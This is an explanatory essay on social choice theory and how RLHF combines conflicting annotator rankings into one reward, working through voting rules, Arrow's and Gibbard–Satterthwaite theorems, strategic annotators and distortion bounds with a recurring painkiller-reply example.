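# Combining different people's preferences into one objective for an AI system: social choice theory and the limits of rankings

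## What does a social choice function take in, and what does it give back?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn the preferences of several agents into one collective decision. Elections are the best-known case, but a committee hiring a colleague or a group of friends picking a restaurant also has to reach one decision when its members disagree. Companies that train AI models now have this problem too. They pay many people to judge which of a model's responses are better, and the judgments conflict, but the training method needs a single objective.

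In 18th-century France, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet each defended a way to pick a winner from voters' rankings, and theorists still argue over which of them was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, medieval writers had anticipated both methods, with Ramon Llull proposing majority votes between pairs of candidates and Nicolas Cusanus a variant of Borda's points system. The modern theory dates from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow considered all voting methods at once and proved that none can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions when there are three or more options. Computer scientists later developed a branch called computational social choice, which has had a workshop every two years since 2006. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with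 Diverse Human Feedback*, observed that little of this work had yet reached the training of modern AI systems.

### Rankings in, a decision out

An agent is anything that holds a preference. It is usually a person, but the mathematics works equally well for a criterion or a group of people with a shared interest. There are n agents and m alternatives, which are the options to choose from.

In the classic model, each agent contributes a linear order, or ranking, of all m alternatives from best to worst. A linear order must be complete (for any two alternatives, one stands above the other), transitive (if x stands above y and y above z, then x stands above z) and free of ties. There are six such orders for three alternatives and 3,628,800 for ten. The list of all n agents' rankings is called the preference profile.

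A social choice function takes a preference profile and returns one alternative. Randomized versions return a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative. A social welfare function takes the same profile and returns a collective ranking, so it also determines which alternatives come second and third.

You can think of either one as a lookup table, with one row for each possible profile and an answer in each row. With three agents and three alternatives, the table has 216 rows, so there are 3^216 different social choice functions, a number with 104 digits. Most are absurd, such as the one that returns the first agent's favorite in every row. Much of the theory consists of stating conditions that rule out the absurd functions and finding which functions remain. One mild condition, anonymity, requires the answer to depend only on how many agents hold each ranking. Every rule below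 satisfies it, so a table of counts is enough to describe a profile.

### One profile, three winners

Suppose a user asks an AI model at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. The developer has three candidate replies: a direct answer (D), a hedged answer that gives general information with warnings (H), and a refusal (R). One hundred annotators, people who compare or rank responses to supply training data, each rank the three replies.

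| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | D | H | R |
| 35 | R | H | D |
| 20 | H | R | D |

Plurality, the rule of most everyday elections, counts first places only. D has 45, R has 35 and H has 20, so D wins.

In each round, instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to the remaining alternative ranked highest on that ballot. It eliminates H first, H's 20 ballots move to R, and R beats D by 55 to 45.

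The Borda count gives an alternative m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place, and so on down to 0, so here the points are 2, 1 and 0. D gets 90 points from its 45 first places. R also gets 90, with 70 from first places and 20 from second places. H wins with 120, with 40 from first places and 80 from second places. Borda is a scoring function, which means it awards fixed points for each position and picks the alternative with the highest total. Plurality is also a scoring function, with points 1, 0 and 0.

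So three respectable rules give three different answers, and no annotator has changed their mind about anything.

Condorcet compared alternatives in head-to-head votes. H beats D by 55 to 45 and R by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one. D loses to both H and R, each time by 55 to 45. Plurality has therefore selected the one reply that a majority would reject in favor of either of the others, a defect Borda pointed out in 1784. Plurality does no better as a social welfare function, because it ranks the replies D, R, H, the reverse of the majority ranking.

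H wins by both Borda's and Condorcet's standards here, but the two can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats each rival head-to-head, yet B has the higher Borda score, 44 to 38. The Borda score adds up a candidate's votes across all head-to-head contests, so B's unanimous win over D makes up for its one-vote loss to C, whereas Condorcet's standard considers only who wins each contest. The entry describes the dispute between the two standards as unsettled. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner, as in Conitzer and colleagues' profile of 23 voters, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

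In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, the plurality, instant-runoff and Borda winners were three different people, as *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes. Bob Kiss took office under instant runoff, although Andy Montroll would have beaten every rival head-to-head. Voters later repealed the system, according to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021). Such cases seem to be rare in public elections. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) reports only two known American elections, including Burlington's, in which instant runoff did not elect the Condorcet winner. Majority cycles are also uncommon. Of the 1,070 Scottish council elections analyzed in *BallotRank* (2026), 1,056 had a Condorcet winner. These figures don't reassure me much about AI training,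 where every prompt has its own set of alternatives and the people ranking them are not choosing among parties.

### What a ranking leaves out

The profile is not enough to determine which of the three replies is best for the annotators, because it contains no information about how strongly each annotator prefers one reply to another.

To pose the question, theorists assume that each agent has a utility for each alternative, which is a number for how good that alternative is for the agent. The welfare of an alternative is the sum of all agents' utilities for it. A ranking is consistent with an agent's utilities if it always places alternatives with higher utility above those with lower utility. The problem is that many different utilities are consistent with the same ranking. Here are three invented sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, that all produce the profile above.

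| Annotators | Everyone cares equally | Those who want D care most | Those who want R care most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (D, H, R) | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 35 (R, H, D) | 10, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 10, 1, 0 |
| 20 (H, R, D) | 10, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Welfare of D | 450 | **505** | 155 |
| Welfare of H | **600** | 175 | 185 |
| Welfare of R | 450 | 145 | **435** |

Each reply is best in one of the three columns. A rule that uses only rankings has to give the same answer in all three, so it must sometimes be wrong. Distortion measures how wrong it can be in the worst case.

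Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, give the usual reasons for asking people for rankings instead of utilities: people find it hard to put numbers on alternatives and much easier to compare and order them. They also note that talk of welfare assumes that utilities exist, that one person's can be compared with another's, and that their sum is the thing worth maximizing. They concede that none of these assumptions holds in every setting. Arrow rejected comparisons between people outright, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

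Leaving out ties is a smaller omission, but it can change the outcome. Arrow's framework allows an agent to be indifferent between two alternatives, while a linear order does not. Suppose the 20 annotators who put H first are indifferent between R and D, and ranked R second only because the form required an answer. If they had tossed coins and split evenly, D would have won the instant runoff by 55 to 45 instead of losing it by the same margin. Data collection for AI models has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an eight-point scale on which annotators record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Because the number of points is even, annotators cannot record a tie. Developers then reduce each answer to a binary signal before training on it, which discards the strength of the preference.

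A profile also contains no information about alternatives that nobody ranked. The best reply to the painkiller question may be a fourth one that first asks whether somebody has just taken an overdose, but no social choice function applied to this profile can return it. This hardly matters in an election, where the ballot lists the candidates. But a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and annotators compare only a handful. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) regard this as a main difference between AI training and classical voting, because what the developer learns has to carry over to responses, prompts and people outside the sample.

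### How an AI developer comes to need a rule

The usual way to train on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and training on problems with checkable solutions, but it is still the main method for teaching style and preferences that are hard to write down. After the preparatory training, it has four steps.

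1. **Comparisons.** Annotators judge which of several responses to a prompt is better. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Developers typically break such rankings into pairs, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 of them.
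2. **A reward model.** The developer takes a language model and adapts it so that, given a prompt and a response, it outputs a single number, the reward.
3. **The Bradley–Terry fit.** The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, on the assumption that the chance of preferring x to y is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). Here u is utility and β is how reliably comparisons follow utility differences. The learned scores stand in for β times u, and only the gaps between them matter: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.
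4. **A new policy.** The policy is the distribution over responses that the model produces for a prompt. Reinforcement learning shifts it toward responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this step.

The penalty in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. The training objective is the average reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ is a weight the developer sets. (Lambert writes β for this weight, but β is already used in step 3.) The penalty is meant to keep the policy from getting high scores with responses that the reward model no longer scores reliably.

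The 100 annotators disagreed, yet each reply ends up with one score, so something has combined their preferences even though nobody held a vote. Take the D/H/R profile and suppose the training data contain all three pairs equally often. The fit cannot reproduce the annotators' choices exactly. Given that 65 percent prefer H to R and 55 percent prefer R to D, the Bradley–Terry formula requires about 69 percent to prefer H to D, but only 55 percent do. The best fit gives D and R the same score and H a score about 0.41 higher, which predicts that H beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. The resulting order is also the Borda order, and Halpern and colleagues explain why the two match.

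Halpern and colleagues object mainly to how easily the compromise is mistaken for a measurement. Under the standard interpretation, annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around one underlying truth. That may be reasonable when annotators are judging which of two summaries is more accurate, but it is much harder to defend for the painkiller question, where 45 people want an answer and 35 want a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

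The last step turns the scores into a lottery, in the social choice sense. In the ideal case, the new policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model produced D, H and R equally often and λ is 1, the trained model gives the hedged answer 43 percent of the time and each of the others 29 percent. If λ is 0.1, it gives the hedged answer 97 percent of the time. The annotators' rankings and the scores are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ.

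## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A reward model gives each reply one score, so the replies can always be ranked from highest to lowest, but majority preferences sometimes can't be put in such an order. Suppose only three annotators rank the replies to the painkiller question: the direct answer (D), the hedged answer (H) and the refusal (R).

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
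| 1 | D | H | R |
| 2 | H | R | D |
| 3 | R | D | H |

D beats H, H beats R, and R beats D, each by two votes to one. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Whichever reply the developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

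No set of scores can match these majorities, because D would have to score higher than H, H higher than R, and R higher than D. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with the same numbers in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority means the winner scores about 0.69 higher than the loser. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle of scores must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

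### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if no pair of responses is tied, scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In their simulations with three responses, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. They also proved that, if three or more annotators rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

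The theorem is about the limit as the number of responses grows, but Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. In the original theorem, m counts annotators and n counts responses, the reverse of the usual notation in social choice. If there are three responses and all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles for three annotators are cyclic, or 5.6 percent. With an unlimited number of annotators, the figure rises only to about 8.8 percent. Adding responses has a much larger effect, because every cycle contains a cycle of three and the number of triples grows quickly. Nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at a time, contain 84 triples. With three annotators ranking at random, between four and five of these triples would be cyclic on average.

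Real annotators do not rank at random. The theorem covers uniformly random rankings and also a model in which each response has a weight and annotators tend to rank heavier responses higher. But the weights must stay within fixed bounds, so as the number of responses grows, more of them are about equally popular, and which of two equally popular responses wins a majority is close to a coin toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from uniform rankings can make cycles much less likely.

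A cycle can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. But they prove that the chance of having such a response, called a Condorcet winner, also falls toward zero as responses are added. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. The theorem doesn't show how much harm a cycle does. If the responses in it are about equally popular, putting them in the wrong order may do very little harm.

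Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring how much error inconsistent majorities cause. A reward model that represents two responses identically has to give them the same score, so a coarse representation hides cycles that a finer one exposes. They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the representation became finer, the error from blurring responses together fell and the error from inconsistent majorities rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

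### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and a better one might avoid the problem. Arrow asked whether any social welfare function could satisfy five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives an answer for every possible profile, including the cyclic ones.
- **Ordering:** the answer is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if every agent ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
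- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each agent orders x and y, not on where anyone places z.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no agent whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others think.

He proved that with two or more agents and three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting violates only the ordering condition, and the Borda count violates only independence. In the earlier profile of 100 annotators, D and R tie with 90 Borda points each. If the 45 annotators who rank D first, H second and R third moved R above H, R would rise to 135 points and D would stay at 90, even though nobody changed their mind about D and R.

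A standard proof tracks which groups of agents are decisive. A group is decisive if, for any x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By the Pareto principle, the group of all agents is decisive. The proof shrinks this group until one decisive agent is left.

1. **One victory is enough.** Suppose that all members of a group G rank D above H, everyone else ranks H above D, and the collective ranking puts D above H. Now let G's members rank D, H, R, and let everyone else put H first. D still stands above H, because by independence the position of R cannot affect that contest. H stands above R, because everyone agrees on it. So D stands above R, by transitivity. But the agents outside G could have ordered D and R either way, so G can force D above R against any opposition. Similar steps extend this power to every pair,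 which makes G decisive.
2. **A decisive group can always shrink.** Divide a decisive group of two or more agents into two parts, G1 and G2. Let G1 rank D, H, R, let G2 rank H, R, D, and let everyone else rank R, D, H, as in the cycle above. G1 and G2 both rank H above R, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts D above R, then G1 has prevailed against everyone else, and by step 1 G1 is decisive. If it does not, then D must stand below H. Only G2 ranks H above D, so G2 is decisive.
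3. **One agent remains.** Repeat step 2 until the decisive group has a single member. That agent is a dictator.

Independence does most of the damage here, because it turns one victory in one profile into power over all profiles.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that return only a winner, so a developer can't avoid the problem by training on just the best reply instead of a complete ranking. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known version in 1977. Their key condition, monotonicity, requires that if x wins and the rankings then change, x must still win as long as no agent now ranks it below an alternative they previously ranked it above. With three or more alternatives, the only monotonic social choice functions under which every alternative can win are dictatorships. Plurality fails the condition. D wins the 100-annotator profile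 with 45 first places. If the 20 annotators who rank H, R, D move R to the top, D is still last in their rankings, but R now wins by 55 to 45.

### What happens when annotators misreport

Those 20 annotators have a reason to make that switch even if their real preferences stay the same. If they report honestly, their last choice, D, wins. If they report R first, R wins instead, and 11 of them doing so would be enough.

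Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is general. If a social choice function accepts every profile, always returns one winner, lets at least three alternatives win, and is not a dictatorship, then in some profile a single agent can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A rule with no such profile is called strategyproof. Under instant runoff, R wins the 100-annotator profile, but the 45 annotators who want D can get H, their second choice, by ranking it first. Under Borda, no bloc can gain by misreporting in this profile, but voters can in others. In a 15-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, whose true ranking is y, x, z, w, reports x, y, w, z instead, and x then beats z.

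People with an incentive to lie may not do so. The same entry notes that voters would need detailed knowledge of other people's preferences, and that for some rules the best lie is very hard to compute. But crude exaggeration takes little knowledge. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, while a rating of 0 produces an average of 4, which is closer to the 3 the evaluator wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether or not the evaluator lies.

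*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies such exaggeration in RLHF. In its model, k annotators each judge n fixed pairs of responses. Each response has d known features, and an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights that only the annotator knows. An annotator who lies answers as if they had different weights, and cares only about the trained policy.

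One of their examples has two annotators and two responses, scored on two features that we can call detail and caution. Response A scores 1/2 on both, while response B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. The first annotator values only detail and the second only caution. If both are honest, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 3/4, so a method that maximizes welfare picks A. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the method picks B. The first annotator's actual utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

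Two published RLHF methods for diverse annotators are vulnerable to annotators who lie about their preferences. With one of these methods, a single annotator can, in the worst case, reduce welfare almost to zero by falsely claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Preventing people from gaining by lying about their preferences can also reduce welfare. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof RLHF method with k people giving feedback achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. For a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5 percent. The theorem covers only the worst case, although their abstract makes it sound as if every such method always does k times worse.

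One proposed method extends the median to many features. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians within those margins. An annotator can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. If all k annotators are honest, the shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). For fixed d, this bound goes to zero only if k grows and n grows faster than k².

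Avoiding the 1/k ceiling this way requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This is a strong assumption, because many features of text constrain each other. For example, a reply cannot be both very thorough and very short. The guarantee also requires the median weight to be close to the average weight, which fails if a minority cares about a feature far more than everyone else does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

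### The ways out and what they cost

All these theorems assume that the rule must handle every possible profile, but in practice preferences may have some structure that prevents cycles. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied alternatives that lie on a line, such as tax rates. Preferences over them are single-peaked if each agent has a favorite point and likes alternatives less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Black proved that majorities then never cycle and that, with an odd number of agents, the median agent's favorite is a Condorcet winner. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median favorite is also strategyproof.

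The 100 annotators fit this description when the replies are ordered D, H, R. Counting from the D end, the first 45 annotators favor D and the next 20 favor H, so the median favorite is H. An annotator who favors D cannot pull the median closer to D, because their vote already counts at that end. The three annotators in the cycle do not fit on any line, because the middle reply on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each of their replies is the last choice of one of them.

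This relies on an assumption about people that a developer cannot enforce. The assumption may hold for a question about how cautious a reply should be, but it is much less likely to hold when replies differ in length, tone, accuracy and political slant at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence from deliberative opinion polls that discussion leads people to focus on a shared dimension, but annotators usually work alone.

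The more common response is to weaken independence. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts the usual reason for the condition, that it prevents spoilers. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich, whom 60 percent of voters prefer to Trump.

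But independence also rules out using evidence about how strongly people feel. An annotator who ranks the three replies D, H, R and one who ranks them D, R, H both prefer D to R. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the replies, the expected difference in utility between D and R is larger for the first annotator, who ranks H between them. For instance, if utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, the difference averages 5 for the first annotator and 2.5 for the second.

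Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, which lets the collective order of x and y also depend on how many alternatives each agent places between them. Plurality and instant runoff violate even this condition. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it together with several mild conditions, such as treating all agents and all alternatives alike.

The proof of that result assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite groups by adding a new axiom, that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that are far from Borda and still satisfy the weaker independence condition, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of voters and candidates.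 *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) extends the result to finite electorates with more than three candidates.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken independence in a different way and get a different rule. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, they show that Split Cycle is the only method that satisfies their version of independence together with five widely accepted axioms. Split Cycle disregards the narrowest majority in each cycle and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Relaxing independence therefore leaves the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet unsettled, because the answer depends on which relaxation one accepts.

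Conitzer and colleagues note that Borda copes badly with clones, meaning nearly identical alternatives, and that a chatbot's responses may often be close to each other. Suppose 60 annotators prefer a direct answer, D, to a hedged answer, H, and 40 prefer H to D, so D wins. Now add a copy of H that everyone finds slightly worse than H. The 60 rank D, H, copy, and the 40 rank H, copy, D. D gets 120 points, H gets 140, and H wins. A developer can therefore unintentionally change the winner by sampling two hedged answers and one direct answer.

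Another way around the theorems is a lottery that picks one annotator at random and uses that person's favorite reply. Nobody gains by lying, and everyone has the same chance of deciding. If utilities are never negative, the expected welfare is at least 1/k of the best possible, and no strategyproof method can do better in the worst case. But with the 100 annotators, this lottery returns D 45 percent of the time, R 35 percent, and H, the Condorcet winner, only 20 percent.

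Other lotteries use the head-to-head results. The maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average, gives each reply a one-third chance in the three-annotator cycle. Liu and colleagues analyze Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model. They prove that, in the idealized case with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the trained model mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. For the 100 annotators, though, the model would return H every time, so the 80 people who wanted something else would never get it.

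The drawback of any lottery is that two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be fairer than a fixed answer when the question is controversial. It is harder to defend for questions such as what dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

A developer can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by collecting utilities that can be compared between people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach and derives training procedures that maximize welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups.

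### Do the theorems make alignment impossible?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. Eckersley does not base this argument on Arrow's theorem, on the grounds that the theorem depends on constraints that "may not apply to AI systems", namely that different people's preferences are not comparable and that agents must have an incentive to be honest. The first constraint is part of Arrow's framework, but the second belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

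The pessimism comes from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has at least one very unattractive implication. One possible implication is that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley proposes avoiding such implications with an objective that leaves some comparisons undecided or assigns them probabilities. Breaking a cycle requires leaving at least two comparisons undecided. If D is at least as good as H, and H is at least as good as R, then D must be at least as good as R, so that comparison can't be the only undecided one.

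This is a serious argument about systems that affect who will exist. It is much weaker for a model that ranks replies to a user, and its remedy has a major drawback there. The simplest rule of this kind ranks one alternative above another only if all agents agree. For the 100 annotators, it leaves D, H and R entirely unranked, but the system still has to respond. Eckersley lists options such as asking a human, choosing at random or doing nothing, and concedes that none is ideal.

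Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, goes further and concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Mishra argues this partly on the grounds that Arrow's theorem shows there is no unique voting rule for training AI democratically. Arrow's theorem shows something different, that no rule satisfies all his conditions. Many rules satisfy all of them except independence, and there is no unique rule because one has to choose among those. The paper also misidentifies the winners in its example, where 30 percent of annotators rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. It names output 1 as the plurality winner and output 2 as the majority winner, but output 2 wins under plurality, output 1 wins under instant runoff, and there is no majority winner because the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

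In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that no rule can give two or more people the right to decide certain personal matters, obey the Pareto principle, and avoid cycles whatever people's preferences are. His example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If each man has the right to decide about his own reading, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks those two options in that order, which completes a cycle.

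The theorem does not support Mishra's inference that any model trained with RLHF will violate some private preference of every user. It guarantees only that a conflict occurs in at least one possible profile, which may not be the one a developer faces. The conflict also depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "meddlesome" preferences, since each man cares about what the other reads. An AI model can give different users different replies, so a user's private preference conflicts with other people's preferences only if they object to what that user sees.

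Mishra's example does not produce the intended conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle. Reinforcer A ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and reinforcer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Respecting their rights is supposed to put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, in violation of the Pareto principle. But A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1, so the collective ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies every requirement.

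Conitzer and colleagues draw a more modest lesson from the decades of work since Arrow. To avoid dictators, oligarchies and agents with a veto, a rule that works from rankings has to give up full independence, and many reasonable rules do so. But these rules can disagree. In the cyclic profile of 23 voters, the Borda count ranks the alternatives C, B, A, instant runoff ranks them A, B, C, and Ranked Pairs, which drops the weakest majority in the cycle, ranks them B, C, A. Arrow's theorem gives a developer no basis for choosing among the three rankings, because all three rules violate full independence. Mishra's proposal that developers should disclose their voting rule is therefore a good one, even though the impossibility argument behind it fails.

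## How much welfare can be lost when only rankings are known?

Arrow's theorem does not distinguish mild violations of independence from serious ones. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed judging rules instead by the welfare of the alternatives they pick. They assumed that agents have utilities for the alternatives but that a rule receives only the rankings those utilities produce. A rule's distortion measures how far the welfare of its choice can fall below the maximum.

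Procaccia and Rosenschein considered only rules that return a single winner. According to Boutilier and colleagues, the distortion of such rules is so high that Procaccia and Rosenschein had to assume that utilities equal Borda scores. In 2012 Boutilier and colleagues replaced that assumption with a much weaker one and allowed rules that choose the winner by lottery. Most later work builds on their version.

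### The formula, and why it needs an assumption

The distortion of a rule on a given profile is

max over all utilities consistent with the profile of: (welfare of the best alternative) / (welfare of the rule's choice).

For a lottery, the denominator is the expected welfare. A rule's distortion is the highest value of this ratio on any profile. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the maximum welfare, and a distortion of 4 means that it may achieve only a quarter of the maximum.

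We can imagine that the developer sees the rankings and commits to a reply or a lottery, and an adversary then chooses the most damaging utilities that fit the rankings.

An adversary with no other limits is too strong for the exercise to be useful. Of the 100 annotators from before, 45 rank the painkiller replies D, H, R (direct, hedged, refusal), 35 rank them R, H, D, and 20 rank them H, R, D. If the developer picks H, the adversary can let one of the 45 value D at a million and everyone else value everything at almost nothing, so the ratio has no upper limit. Lotteries do better, but any lottery gives at least one reply a probability of a third or less. Since each reply is somebody's favorite, the adversary can pick that reply and make one of its supporters the only person whose utilities matter, which brings the distortion to at least 3. A uniform lottery, which ignores the rankings,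 also has a distortion of 3. With m alternatives the same argument gives m, so using the rankings can't improve the worst case.

Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume that each agent's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, so everyone has the same number of "utility points" to distribute. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, also defend this assumption as fair, because it puts everyone on the same scale while preserving the relative strength of each person's preferences. But it also means that an annotator who hardly cares counts as much as one who cares a great deal. There are other ways to normalize utilities, and some of the bounds depend on which one is used.

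Assuming that each person's utilities sum to 1 does not solve the original problem. After rescaling, D is still best in one of the three invented sets of utilities for these annotators, H in another and R in the third.

### The 100 annotators again

For each reply the developer might pick, these are the most damaging utilities:

| Reply picked | The 45 (D, H, R) value | The 35 (R, H, D) value | The 20 (H, R, D) value | Best reply's welfare | Picked reply's welfare | Distortion |
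|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | all three equally | only R | H and R equally | 60 (R) | 15 | 4 |
| R | only D | all three equally | only H | 56.7 (D) | 11.7 | 4.86 |
| H | only D | only R | all three equally | 51.7 (D) | 6.7 | 7.75 |

H does worst, although it is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. D, which loses both of its head-to-head votes, does best.

The reason is that only a first place guarantees any welfare. An annotator's three utilities sum to 1, so their first choice must have a utility of at least 1/3, but their second choice may have a utility of 0. D's 45 first places therefore guarantee it a welfare of 15, while H's 20 first places guarantee it only 6.7. H won the Borda count because of its 80 second places, which add nothing to this guarantee.

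A uniform lottery over the three replies has a distortion of only 1.9. The utilities of the 100 annotators always add up to 100, so the lottery's expected welfare is 33.3. No reply can have welfare above 63.3, which D reaches if the 45 annotators value only D and the other 55 value all three replies equally. Dividing 63.3 by 33.3 gives 1.9.

The uniform lottery beats every way of picking a single reply, even though it ignores the rankings, because the adversary has to choose the utilities before the draw. But it still returns H a third of the time, and if the utilities are those in the last row of the table, H is just as bad when drawn. An average over draws matters more to a developer whose model will answer the same question thousands of times than to a committee that decides once. The lottery also benefits from these annotators' disagreement. If all 100 ranked D first and valued nothing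 else, its distortion would be 3, while any sensible rule would pick D and have a distortion of 1.

### A floor under every rule

The best distortion a lottery can guarantee depends on m, the number of alternatives. Boutilier and colleagues proved that on some profiles every lottery has a distortion of at least a constant multiple of √m.

Suppose 1,000 agents rank 100 alternatives. The agents form ten groups of 100, each group has a different favorite, and the rest of the rankings can be anything. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favorites, call it x, a probability of 1/10 or less. An adversary can then choose the agents' values so that x's supporters value only x and the other 900 agents value all 100 alternatives equally, at 1/100 each.

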